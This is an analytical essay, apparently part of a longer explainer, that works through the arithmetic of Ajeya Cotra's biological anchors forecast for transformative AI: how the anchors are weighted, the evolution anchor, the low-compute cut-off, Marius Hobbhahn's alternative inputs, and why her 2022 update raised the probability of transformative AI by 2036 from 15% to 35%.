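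The extra width comes mainly from uncertainty about the size of the network. In the medium-horizon anchor, a network that does ten times as much computation per second also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs about six times as much data and about 60 times as much training computation. In the genome anchor, the genome sets the number of parameters, so the same increase in computation per second raises training computation only tenfold. The genome anchor also has fewer parameters than the largest networks of 2020, so Cotra did not have to extrapolate the scaling law as far.

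We can illustrate the effect with bell curves on a logarithmic scale. This table shows the share of each anchor that would be affordable in 2036 for different standard deviations, using the distances that allow for each anchor's own rate of algorithmic progress:

| Anchor | 2 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 54% | 52% | 52% |
| Genome | 13% | 22% | 30% |
| Medium horizon | 11% | 20% | 29% |
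| Long horizon | 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

These percentages are illustrations, not outputs of Cotra's spreadsheet. A standard deviation of about 4.5 orders of magnitude seems reasonable for the three neural network anchors, because the draft's low-compute cut-off removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability, and a bell curve centred on 10³¹ FLOP with this spread would lose about that much. The genome anchor's distribution is narrower, so one of the smaller spreads is a better guess for it.

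On these assumptions, the medium-horizon anchor gives about a 29% chance that enough computation is affordable by 2036, and the genome anchor gives 13–22%.

The short-horizon anchor gives a probability of about 50% whatever its spread, because its median is close to the affordable amount of compute. Rounding the median also makes little difference. If the median is really 10³² FLOP, as Epoch AI reports, a spread of 4.5 orders of magnitude still puts about 43% of the probability at or below the affordable amount.

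The long-horizon anchor is the most sensitive to the shape of the distribution. Its median compute requirement is a million times too expensive in 2036, so any probability by that year comes from the far lower tail, where a bell curve is only a guess. For long-horizon training to be affordable by then, the brain-sized network would probably have to be much smaller than Cotra expected.

Astral Codex Ten also re-ran her spreadsheet with different inputs, including a slower fall in the price of computation, a spending cap of 0.1% of GDP instead of 1%, and faster algorithmic progress. Four of the anchors still gave dates between 2030 and 2070. The long-horizon and evolution anchors still came last. The long-horizon anchor had only about a 40% chance of being affordable by 2100, and the evolution anchor probably wasn't affordable this century.

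### The evolution anchor

To estimate the computation done by evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first nervous systems by the computation all animals' nervous systems did each second. Animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago, a span she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds.

Most of the animals in the calculation are nematodes, which are tiny worms. Somewhere between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra assumed that each worm does about 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ worms, that comes to 10²⁵ FLOP per second. The seven billion people alive today do almost as much, at about 7 × 10²⁴, but for most of evolutionary history there were no people and probably about as many tiny animals as now. She therefore used the nematode figure for the whole period:

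10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra thought researchers could be more efficient than evolution. Natural populations are as large as their habitats allow, which is probably far larger than a search for intelligence needs, and survival is a noisy test of ability. She nevertheless left the median at 10⁴¹. The estimate already omits some things that might matter, such as the precursors of neurons and the DNA of early animals. Lowering it by several OOMs would also have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which would be odd because it represents a less efficient kind of training. Instead of lowering the median, she gave the distribution a spread of about five OOMs, with a long tail towards lower requirements. A bell curve with that spread would put about 4% of the probability within reach in 2036, and the longer lower tail would add a little more.

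There is good reason to doubt that evolution is a useful guide to how much computation training takes. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than the world's nematodes perform in a second, so on a strict reading of the evolution anchor it should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, make the same point about GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or about two seconds of evolution by Cotra's estimate.

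Ahuja and Schmidt spent two months in 2023 re-examining the anchor. They built on a calculation by Ege Erdil, who treated the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. Dividing the energy the Earth receives by this limit gives the most computation that could have taken place. Erdil then made large deductions, for example because real systems use much more energy than the minimum and most sunlight plays no part in evolution. He arrived at about 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

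Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human body or a human brain. They argued that people get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average, so this should still give an upper bound:

| Energy efficiency used | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human body | 1.8 × 10³⁵ | 1.8 × 10³⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Human brain | 1.7 × 10³⁶ | 8.7 × 10³⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁴⁰ |

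The choice of efficiency doesn't fully explain these figures. The Earth's energy budget in Erdil's calculation is 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, or 4 × 10³³ joules over a billion years. A brain uses about 20 watts to do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and at that efficiency the whole budget would power about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound is millions of times lower, presumably because they also exclude nearly all of the sunlight. The result depends on that exclusion at least as much as on the brain's efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt published their work as a draft and were doubtful about converting evolution into FLOP at all.

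Their revision hardly changes the probability for 2036. They suggest that readers who accept the method might lower the anchor from 10⁴¹ FLOP to about 2 × 10⁴⁰. With a five-OOM spread, that raises the share of the anchor's distribution that is affordable in 2036 from about 4% to 5%. Using their best guesses instead would raise it to perhaps 12–15%, because the anchor would then require about as much compute as the long-horizon one. Since Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a tenth of the total weight, even this larger change adds about one percentage point to the overall probability. Their lowest estimate is still more than three OOMs above what would be affordable in 2036.

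Most of the other criticisms that Ahuja and Schmidt collected would make the anchor more expensive:

- Jennifer Lin and Nuño Sempere pointed out that rerunning evolution would also mean simulating an environment. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a simulation of the atmosphere would add about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are tiny next to 10⁴¹.
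- A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose argued that a true upper bound should include every molecule, and put it at about 10⁶⁰ FLOP.
- Erdil considered the possibility that evolution on Earth was unusually lucky. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anybody on them to ask how hard it was, so our own history may make it look too easy. He thought that allowing for this could raise the requirement by up to six OOMs, or not at all if the important steps happened recently.

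None of these can lower the 2036 probability by much, because the evolution anchor contributes less than one percentage point to begin with.

Marius Hobbhahn's criticism could have a larger effect. He argued that evolutionary search is much less efficient than the methods researchers use, and he would cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. If those seven points were all reassigned to the short-horizon anchor, the probability of affording enough computation by 2036 would rise by about three percentage points.

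## How do the weights and the low-compute cut-off shape the early years?

Each anchor contributes its weight multiplied by the chance that somebody can afford its compute requirement by 2036. The short-horizon anchor has a weight of 20% and supplies about half of the spreadsheet's 18% probability. The long-horizon and evolution anchors have a combined weight of 25% but supply less than one percentage point.

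### Where the weights come from

Cotra set these weights in Part 3 of the draft:

| Anchor | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% |
| None of them | 10% | 100% |

Some summaries give different weights. Epoch AI gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. That can't be right, because Cotra says the weights on the three anchors that need the least compute add up to 35%, and with Epoch AI's figures they would add up to 30%. Using Epoch AI's weights would lower the probability for 2036 by about two points.

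She told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise, and that almost all the criticism she received was about them. Some readers thought the compute in the lifetime anchor would be enough, while others thought it would take at least as much as evolution used.

An anchor's weight reflects how likely Cotra thinks it is that the anchor gives the right amount of computation, whatever the training method. If researchers built a transformative model using an amount well within the lifetime anchor's range, she would count that anchor as correct, even if the training did not resemble a human childhood at all. A reader can therefore find the biological analogies far-fetched and still accept the weights.

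She started with the evolution anchor, which requires the most compute. She put 90% on that anchor or a lower one being enough, leaving 10% for none of them. A training run on the scale of evolution would be almost 20 orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable in 2020. It could train a model over eight orders of magnitude larger than those of the time, on far more data than existing trends suggest it would need. She doubted that even experts could be confident such a run would fail, since most of them had never considered one. She thought 25% for "none of them" was also defensible, but she couldn't see how to defend 50%.

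Next she put 80% on training a transformative model taking no more compute than the long-horizon anchor estimated. That estimate could be too low if standard training methods get stuck on poor solutions however large the run, if the brain does much more computation than she assumed, or if a model needs far more data. She saw no strong reason to expect any of these. Simple training methods had already produced many useful skills, including language modelling. The framework also implied that the models of 2020 should be less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which did not seem obviously wrong to her.

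Then she divided the 80%:

- Lifetime, 5%: her doubts about data and markets kept this weight low. Some people had told her that the right curriculum would let a model learn the basics quickly and then take over its own learning. She was not persuaded, but she gave their judgement some weight.
- Short horizon, 20%: the various ways of shortening the horizon might together make long practice unnecessary. Several researchers also told her that learning to predict what happens next could plausibly dominate the cost of training.
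- Genome, 10%: she gave it this much mainly as a possible guide to how much long-horizon data a model needs.
- Medium horizon, 30%: this was her favourite. If the natural horizon for learning new skills is several months, she found it easier to believe that clever training could shorten it by two or three orders of magnitude than by five or six.
- Long horizon, 15%: this is what remains of the 80%.

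The evolution anchor's 10% is also a remainder, 90% minus 80%. This matters because her doubts about high-compute anchors affect the early years very differently from her doubts about low-compute ones. She could move five points between the long-horizon and evolution anchors without visibly changing the probability for 2036.

In Part 3 she gives the last 10% to the possibility that none of the anchors is enough, and assumes that in that case nobody develops TAI this century. She calls this assumption somewhat conservative. The spreadsheet relaxes it slightly by reducing the 10% to 3% by 2100. If the reduction is steady, only about one and a half percentage points return to the anchors by 2036, which adds a fraction of a point to the probability for that year.

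### The low-compute cut-off

Some of the anchors' distributions extended to amounts of computation that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra thought it unlikely that so little would be enough, so she cut these amounts down before combining the anchors. She removed all the probability below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what AlphaStar had used, and left everything above 10²⁷ FLOP alone. Between the two, the penalty shrinks steadily with each order of magnitude:

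| Requirement | Cost at her 2020 price | Share of probability kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | $1 million | 0% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $10 million | 25% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $100 million | 50% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $1 billion | 75% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $10 billion | 100% |

The cut-off removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The other anchors each lost less than 5%.

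She then rescaled each distribution to add up to 100% again. Rescaling hides an anchor's bad prediction, so she also considered the lost probability when she chose the weights. She describes this as counting against the lifetime anchor by almost a factor of two. Losing 30% of a distribution justifies a factor of only about 1.4, so she either rounded generously or included some of her other doubts.

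### Does an empty market show that TAI was unaffordable?

Cotra bases the cut-off on what she calls an "efficient markets" argument, which she also used against the lifetime anchor. She argues that if training a transformative model took so little compute, somebody would already have built one, or at least built models with a massive economic impact.

She also argued that technology tends to advance without large jumps. A cheap transformative model would very quickly raise the yearly value of AI from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions. World economic growth would go straight from about 3% to about 30% a year.

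The cut-off does not assume perfectly efficient markets. Cotra told Filan that if a transformative model cost $1 million, someone would very likely have built one already, but that if it cost $30 billion, she could infer nothing from the fact that none existed. In a fully efficient market, someone would have paid the $30 billion too. Filan pointed out that a developer might hold back if it thought the technology could cause a catastrophe. Cotra did not expect the relevant companies to be so altruistic.

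The argument for the cut-off is weakest in what it assumes companies knew. Suppose a $100 million training run has some chance of producing a model worth $1 trillion to its developer. The run is worth funding on average if that chance is better than one in 10,000, or one in 1,000 if the whole project costs ten times as much as the run. Before the cut-off was applied, Cotra's distributions gave better odds than that. No company took the gamble, so companies either had good evidence that it would fail or were not making this calculation. The second seems much more likely to me for most companies in 2020, when a careful attempt to estimate the compute required produced a range of 22 orders of magnitude.

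Timing is also a problem, because Part 3 defines the requirement as the computation that would be enough after researchers had tried for about two to five years. AlphaStar was the most compute-intensive training run of 2019, so by July 2020 researchers had worked at 10²³ FLOP for about a year, and nobody had published a run anywhere near 10²⁵. Even if 10²⁵ FLOP were enough, we would not have expected to see the finished model by then.

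Later events suggest that companies did overlook something valuable. GPT-4's training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost $200 million at Cotra's 2020 price, which several companies could have paid. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the revenue of frontier AI companies in late 2025 at around $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. Large language models could therefore be worth billions even though nobody was earning billions from them in 2020. The comparison is imperfect, since the models behind that revenue used better algorithms than those of 2020 and many used more computation than GPT-4.

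But GPT-4 also supports the cut-off more directly. Its developers had better algorithms than were available in 2020, and it still did not speed up economic growth tenfold, so a requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP or less looks unlikely, whatever investors believed in 2020. The growth in revenue also fits Cotra's expectation of intermediate stages. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates it to $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, about six years later, but warns that revenue trends change all the time.

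So the absence of a transformative model in 2020 was weak evidence that none was affordable. Lowering the probability of low compute requirements was reasonable, but the market argument alone does not justify setting any of that probability to zero. The argument is weakest near the top of the range, where a company would have had to risk billions of dollars on an untested idea.

### Adding up the anchors

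The table gives estimates of how much each anchor contributes by 2036. They use 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute, which matches the spreadsheet's spending assumption, adjusted for each anchor's rate of algorithmic progress. They treat the distributions as bell curves, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude for the neural network anchors, two for the genome anchor, and five for the lifetime and evolution anchors.

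| Anchor | Weight | Chance of being affordable by 2036 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 70% | 3.5 points |
| Short horizon | 20% | 48% | 9.6 points |
| Genome | 10% | 9% | 0.9 points |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 17% | 5.1 points |
| Long horizon | 15% | 2% | 0.3 points |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 0.3 points |
| None of them | 10% | 0% | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | | about 20% |

The total is two or three percentage points above the spreadsheet's 17–18%. Rounding in the short-horizon median could explain most of the gap, since a median of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³¹ lowers the total to about 18%. A standard deviation of 4.5 orders of magnitude for the neural network anchors fits the amount that the cut-off removed, but it gives a total of 23–24%. That is too high, so the 29% chance this standard deviation implies for the medium-horizon anchor is probably too high as well.

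The lifetime and short-horizon anchors together have a quarter of the weight but account for about two-thirds of the total probability by 2036. Adding one percentage point of weight to the lifetime anchor raises that probability as much as adding four to the medium-horizon anchor.

The cut-off has only a modest effect by 2036. Without it, the chance that the required compute is affordable by then would be about 79% instead of 70% for the lifetime anchor, and 53% instead of 48% for the short-horizon anchor. With the same weights, this would raise the total probability by about 1.5 percentage points. If Cotra had also undone her penalty on the lifetime anchor by giving it a weight of 7–10%, the total would rise by another one to three points.

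The effect is proportionally larger in the 2020s. All the probability she removed lay below 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the compute her assumptions make affordable in 2025. Restoring it would add nearly three percentage points by that year, while the actual spreadsheet reaches only 5% by 2028.

### Changing the weights

A reader who thinks long practice is less important than Cotra did might move ten points of weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one. By our arithmetic, this adds ten points times the difference between 48% and 2%, or about five points, raising the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 18% to about 23%.

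More sceptical weights can cut the 18% by more than half. Cotra put 80% on the long-horizon anchor or one needing less compute, but she could see how someone might put only a third there. That group supplies nearly all the probability by 2036, so scaling it down in proportion gives roughly 7 or 8%, again on our arithmetic. This assumes that the removed weight goes to "none of them". If it all went to the evolution anchor instead, the result would be about 9%. Under either assumption, a change that Cotra considered defensible brings the forecast below the 10% that Karnofsky had claimed in 2016.

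Raising "none of them" from 10% to 25%, which she also thought defensible, does much less. It lowers the 18% to about 15%.

Cotra told Filan that she first weighted all the anchors equally, and that this gave much the same probability of TAI within 30 years. When he asked, she agreed that the probabilities for five and ten years were quite different. If each anchor gets 15%, with 10% kept for "none of them", the probability by 2036 rises by only two or three points, but the probability by 2030 rises from about 8% to about 12%. The 2030 figure rises more because the lifetime anchor's weight triples, and it is the only anchor with a better than even chance of being affordable that soon.

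*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* similarly observes that the model's estimates barely change if we keep the medium-horizon anchor and remove all the others. This fairly describes the median, but not the early years. With 90% of the weight on the medium-horizon anchor, the probability by 2036 would be about 15%, and the probability by 2030 would fall by half, to about 4%.

Even a 90% weight on the lifetime anchor would give only about a 50% chance of TAI by 2030. Someone who expects TAI by then has to change the compute requirements themselves, or the assumptions about how quickly computation and algorithms improve.

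Some of Cotra's readers favoured lower compute requirements. One commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* called it the best thing ever written on the subject but thought the distribution of requirements should be substantially lower. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate with Cotra and Ege Erdil, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said his own distribution was centred a few orders of magnitude below hers. Lowering every requirement by three orders of magnitude would have about the same effect as nine extra years of growth in affordable compute. The spreadsheet's probability for 2036 would then be around 35%, with no change to the weights.

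### Hobbhahn's version

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published the most detailed alternative set of inputs in 2022. His best guess put the median at 2036, 16 years earlier than the spreadsheet's, and the tenth percentile at 2025. He also gave an aggressive version:

| | Cotra, best guess (2020) | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% |
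| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Model's computation per subjective second, compared with the brain's | 10 times | one-third | one-tenth |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Time for FLOP per dollar to double | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
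| Tenth percentile | about 2032 | about 2025 | before 2025 |
| Median | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 |

Hobbhahn gave the genome anchor almost no weight because he found it implausible to translate bytes of DNA into parameters of a neural network. He cut the evolution anchor's weight partly because developers can build human knowledge into their systems and skip large parts of evolution's search. He also thought Cotra had gone too far in ruling out amounts of computation that companies could already afford. He thought it possible, though not likely, that the next generation or two of models after those of 2022 would be transformative.

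Hobbhahn's largest change was to the size of the model. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would use ten times as much computation as the brain, but Hobbhahn thought it could use less computation than the brain. He suspected that human brains are larger than they would need to be with more data, because people learn from little data, one experience at a time. An AI system can learn from far more data and process much of it in parallel.

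He expected faster algorithmic progress because language models seemed to be improving faster than the image classifiers in Cotra's main source. He also counted improvements in the software that runs AI chips and expected AI to help with the research. His only change in the other direction was to expect the price of computation to fall more slowly, and he later decided this was probably wrong.

The new weights account for only a small part of the difference. If we put Hobbhahn's weights into the sum above and change nothing else, the probability by 2036 rises from about 20% to 25%. His smaller model cuts the compute needed to train the neural network anchors by a factor of about 500, which adds roughly another 20 points. Faster algorithms, partly offset by slower hardware progress, add about eight more. The total is about 53%, close to the 50% that his median implies.

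His 50% is the chance that somebody can afford the training run, so it is comparable to the spreadsheet's 18%, not Cotra's 15%. He guessed that engineering, training and deploying the model could take up to four more years. His personal forecast in 2022, which allowed for disruptions such as wars and pandemics, had a later median of about 2041. In December 2023 he moved the median to 2030 or earlier and said that even his aggressive version now seemed too conservative.

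## What did the 2022 update change, and why did the 2036 figure more than double?

In August 2022 Cotra more than doubled the probability she gave to TAI by 2036 and brought her median forward by ten years. The first reason she listed was that she had lowered her bar for TAI. She had come to think an AI that could do most AI research would be enough, because it could quickly produce systems that do everything else.

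| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| Chance by 2030 | 8% (spreadsheet) | 15% |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Reaches 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Cotra's probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which roughly tripled the odds, from 0.18 (0.15 / 0.85) to 0.54 (0.35 / 0.65). By Bayes' rule, this means that what she had learned since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. She counted further thinking as well as new observations as part of what she had learned. Her probability for 2050 rose from 50% to 60%, which raised the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

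The forecast rises fastest in the 2030s:

| Period | Average percentage points per year | Yearly chance if TAI has not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 1.9 | 2.0% |
| 2030–2036 | 3.3 | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 3.8 | 6.4% |
| 2040–2050 | 1.0 | 2.2% |

The new forecast is still within the range Cotra called defensible in 2020, and its median matches the one Grilo and Holm report for her aggressive spreadsheet.

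### A personal forecast, not a new model run

The 15% came from the model, with a small downward adjustment, whereas the 35% is Cotra's personal forecast. She explained which of the model's assumptions she now doubted and in which direction, but gave no new value for most of them. She described her numbers as volatile and said she found weighing the considerations "fraught and stressful".

Cotra does not appear to have published a re-run of the spreadsheet. Hadshar describes the 2022 essay as an update to the model, but she built her own comparison on the 2020 spreadsheet and found a new value for only one input, the price of computation. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, also treats the 2020 report and Cotra's "personal updates" as separate, and he thought his criticisms applied to both.

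So nobody can split the 20-point rise exactly among her reasons, but we can estimate how much some of them would change the 2020 model's probability for 2036, using the same bell curves as in the sum of the anchors above. Before any changes, that sum gives about 20% instead of the spreadsheet's 18%, so the changes are more informative than the totals.

### Automating AI research first

Cotra listed seven reasons for shorter timelines, roughly in order of importance. The first was that she now thought a less capable model could be transformative. In 2020 she had expected virtual remote workers to speed up technology mainly by adding a huge number of scientists. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because AI would then improve much faster and the improved systems could automate the rest of science.

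In her simplified example, human researchers need ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If they suddenly get AI systems that speed up their field tenfold, they need only one year.

This affects two of the model's inputs. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so a smaller network might be enough. She also thought AI research was unusually easy to learn from short tasks, which reduces the effective horizon length.

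Cotra didn't say how much smaller the network could be, but the model is sensitive to this. A network a third as large does a third of the computation per subjective second and needs less data by a factor of about 2.4, so training it takes about a seventh of the computation. On our bell curves, that alone adds five or six percentage points to the probability for 2036.

Some readers doubted that faster researchers would mean much faster progress. One pointed out that researchers need computation to run experiments, and that recent records on difficult benchmarks had mostly come from fairly simple techniques and a lot of computing power. If half the time needed to make progress is spent waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. A tenfold speed-up requires waiting to take up no more than a tenth of the time, unless the AI researchers also find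 ways to learn more from each experiment.

I think this is the most serious objection to the lower bar. It doesn't rule out a large speed-up, but Cotra's example simply assumes one.

Another reader asked whether the ability to automate AI research was the kind of "deep core of intelligence" that Cotra said she did not expect anyone to stumble upon. She replied that coding models already automated small parts of a researcher's work and would take over increasingly complex parts. She thought this could happen quickly, but she didn't expect a long quiet period followed by a sudden jump.

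### Less need to learn new skills

Cotra's second reason follows from the first. She had argued for long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do. By 2022 she thought the first transformative models could lack this ability.

AI research might not require efficient learning, for several reasons. There is an enormous amount of code to learn from, including public code, companies' private code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes, and data generated by slightly smaller models. Code also preserves much of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind its result. A model that has studied far more examples than any person could study might need to learn little on the job. And even systems that learn inefficiently could try huge numbers of small changes to network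 designs and training methods, and keep the ones that work.

One reader accepted that this kind of search would produce some progress but doubted it would produce an explosion. Small changes might soon run out, and in the model, improvements of a factor of ten or more would be needed to bring the longer-horizon anchors within reach.

Cotra had not changed her mind about how hard efficient learning is. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that training for it was cheaper than she had thought, and she rejected two examples that others had put forward:

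- Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, such as translating English sentences into French. But a bilingual person would see the pattern immediately, so this is a very short learning task.
- EfficientZero, a game-playing program, learned how each video game works from about two hours of play. Cotra thought the right comparison was the time a person needs to see what is going on and what to aim for, which is more like 15 to 60 seconds.

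A reader replied that the second comparison is unfair because an adult already knows a lot about moving objects. Cotra would have been more impressed by a model that trained on several video games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours, or by one that did well on language tasks after reading only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

### The "GPT-N" anchor

Her third reason was a new anchor, in effect a seventh, based on "GPT-N", a future successor to GPT-3 scaled up until it is about as large as the brain. Under this anchor, a transformative model takes about as much computation to train as GPT-N would. Its training need not be limited to predicting text. Cotra thought developers would most likely add reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but with far less data than in the original training run.

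The short-horizon anchor already included this possibility, but only at the bottom of its range. A language model's horizon is about one subjective second, while the anchor's midpoint is 32, so GPT-N needs about 32 times less computation, or 1.5 OOMs less. The short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP becomes:

10³¹ FLOP / 32 ≈ 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP

With the 2020 assumptions about growth, the median amount of computation for GPT-N becomes affordable in about 2032, compared with 2036 for the short-horizon median. On our bell curves, GPT-N has about a 67% chance of being affordable by 2036, compared with 48% for the short-horizon anchor and 17% for the medium-horizon one.

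Cotra said she gave the new anchor significant weight, but she didn't say how much or which anchors she took it from. Moving ten points of weight to it would add about five percentage points to the probability for 2036 if they came from the medium-horizon anchor, and about two if they came from the short-horizon anchor.

There may not be enough text to train such a model. One reader put the draft's median requirement at 22 trillion data points and cited the blogger nostalgebraist's estimate of about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text, about a seventh of the requirement. Developers could also use audio, video and private text, or make up for less data with more computation. Another reader expected researchers to find much more data-efficient methods within a couple of years, since data had only just become a bottleneck.

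### Growth that speeds itself up

Cotra's fourth reason for the update was that spending, hardware and algorithms can speed each other up, a point she credited to the researcher Carl Shulman and to further work by Tom Davidson. The 2020 model had extended past trends in all three, and Cotra admitted that she had not put very much thought into these trendlines.

She now preferred to estimate how much progress a given increase in research investment produces, and then forecast the investment. If AI products become profitable, companies will invest more in chips and algorithms than past trends suggest. AI systems that aren't transformative might also do part of the research, which could increase total research effort more than hiring people could.

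She gave no new growth rates, but another of her guesses suggests that she expected spending to rise faster than she had in 2020. In a footnote, she gave about a 15% chance that training TAI would cost less than $10 billion. In the 2020 spreadsheet, the largest training run does not cost $10 billion until about 2033, and interpolating her 2022 forecast gives about a 25% chance of TAI by then. If spending followed the spreadsheet, any TAI that arrived before then would cost less than $10 billion to train, so the chance of that would be at least 25%. Her two guesses are consistent only if spending grows faster than in the spreadsheet. She held the 15% loosely, though, so this is only a hint about her views.

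Cotra's seven reasons did not separately include the draft's slow rate of algorithmic progress, although this feedback would speed that progress up. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later faulted the slow rate most.

### Two years of progress

The fifth and sixth reasons were about what AI systems had done since 2020.

The draft gave an 80% probability that scaling up existing methods, with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, would produce a transformative model. Deep learning could have stalled between 2020 and 2022 but didn't. Cotra called this a modest update because she had expected continued progress. Raising the 80% to 90%, and scaling up the anchors it covers in proportion, would add only about two percentage points to the spreadsheet's 18%.

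Progress on some benchmarks was also notably faster than forecasters had predicted, most clearly on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Cotra was unsure how much weight to give this and thought perhaps she should have given it more.

Her framework made such results hard to interpret because it compares models with animal brains by the amount of computation they do, which gives little idea of what a model should be able to do at a given time. As an example, she asked how good a mouse would be at coding if people had bred mice for millennia to write code. She had therefore not followed particular abilities closely, and would have deferred to skilled forecasters about them.

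### A nearly tenfold correction to the price of computation

The last reason was that Cotra had overestimated the price of computation in 2020. Her original figure was 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Hadshar quotes the three corrections:

| Correction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's A100 chip, released in late 2020, did more per dollar than the V100 | 2–3 |
| Large companies paid less than the V100's rental price of about $1 an hour | 2–3 |
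| Developers used about half of a chip's maximum speed, up from about a third | 1.5 |

If the first two factors are each 2.5, the product is 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. With the low and high ends of their ranges, it is 6 and 13.5 respectively.

The first correction mostly reflects the V100's age. Cotra says the chip came out in 2018, so its price was a better guide to FLOP per dollar in that year than in 2020. At her rate of progress, FLOP per dollar would improve by a factor of 1.7 in two years.

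She left that rate unchanged, at a doubling every 2.5 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which combined two datasets covering several hundred graphics chips, found about the same rate. The whole curve therefore moves up by the same factor in every year:

| For 2036, with the spreadsheet's spending | 2020 draft | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $21 billion | $21 billion |
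| FLOP per dollar | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| FLOP in the run | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10³⁰ |
| 2020-equivalent compute | 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 7 × 10³¹ FLOP |

If spending grows at the faster rate given in the draft's text, the last figure rises from 1.5 × 10³¹ to 1.4 × 10³² FLOP. Either way, the short-horizon median is now comfortably affordable in 2036.

In the spreadsheet, affordable compute grows by about a third of an order of magnitude a year around this time, so the correction equals about three years of growth. Moving the curve three years earlier raises the probability for 2036 from 18% to about 23%. Our bell curves give a slightly larger rise of about seven points. The reason Cotra listed last could therefore account for a quarter to a third of the 20-point increase.

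The correction should also have a small effect in the other direction. If computation was nearly ten times cheaper than Cotra thought, companies in 2020 could afford nearly ten times as much of it, so the low-compute cut-off should be higher. We estimate that raising it by one OOM would lower the 2036 probability by less than one percentage point.

### How much of the change was new evidence?

We can sort the seven reasons by the kind of change they represent:

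| Reason | Part of the model it changes | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research is enough | Model size and horizon | New view of the milestone |
| Efficient learning may be unnecessary | Horizon | Follows from the new milestone |
| GPT-N anchor | Anchor weights | An old possibility made explicit |
| Spending and research speed each other up | Growth rates | Better modelling |
| Deep learning kept scaling | The 80% on scaling | New evidence |
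| Fast benchmark progress | No single input | New evidence |
| Cheaper computation | FLOP per dollar | Mostly a corrected mistake |

Only the fifth and sixth are mainly about developments in AI after the draft, and Cotra put them near the bottom of her list. Most of the update came from thinking harder about what TAI requires and how it might arrive. That is a good reason to change a forecast, but it means the rise from 15% to 35% doesn't measure how much faster AI progressed than expected between 2020 and 2022.

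The new milestone also makes the two figures harder to compare. Cotra may have meant that the transformed economy she forecast in 2020 will arrive sooner because AI will speed up the research needed to get there. In that case, the 15% and the 35% are probabilities of the same event. But if she now counted TAI as having arrived once AI could do most AI research, part of the increase comes from forecasting an earlier event.

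In her example, automated research does ten years of work in one, so the AI scientist would arrive a year after the AI researcher. Shifting the 2022 forecast a year later would give about 32% by 2036. If research sped up only threefold, the gap would be more than three years and the figure would be about 24%, still well above the original 15%.

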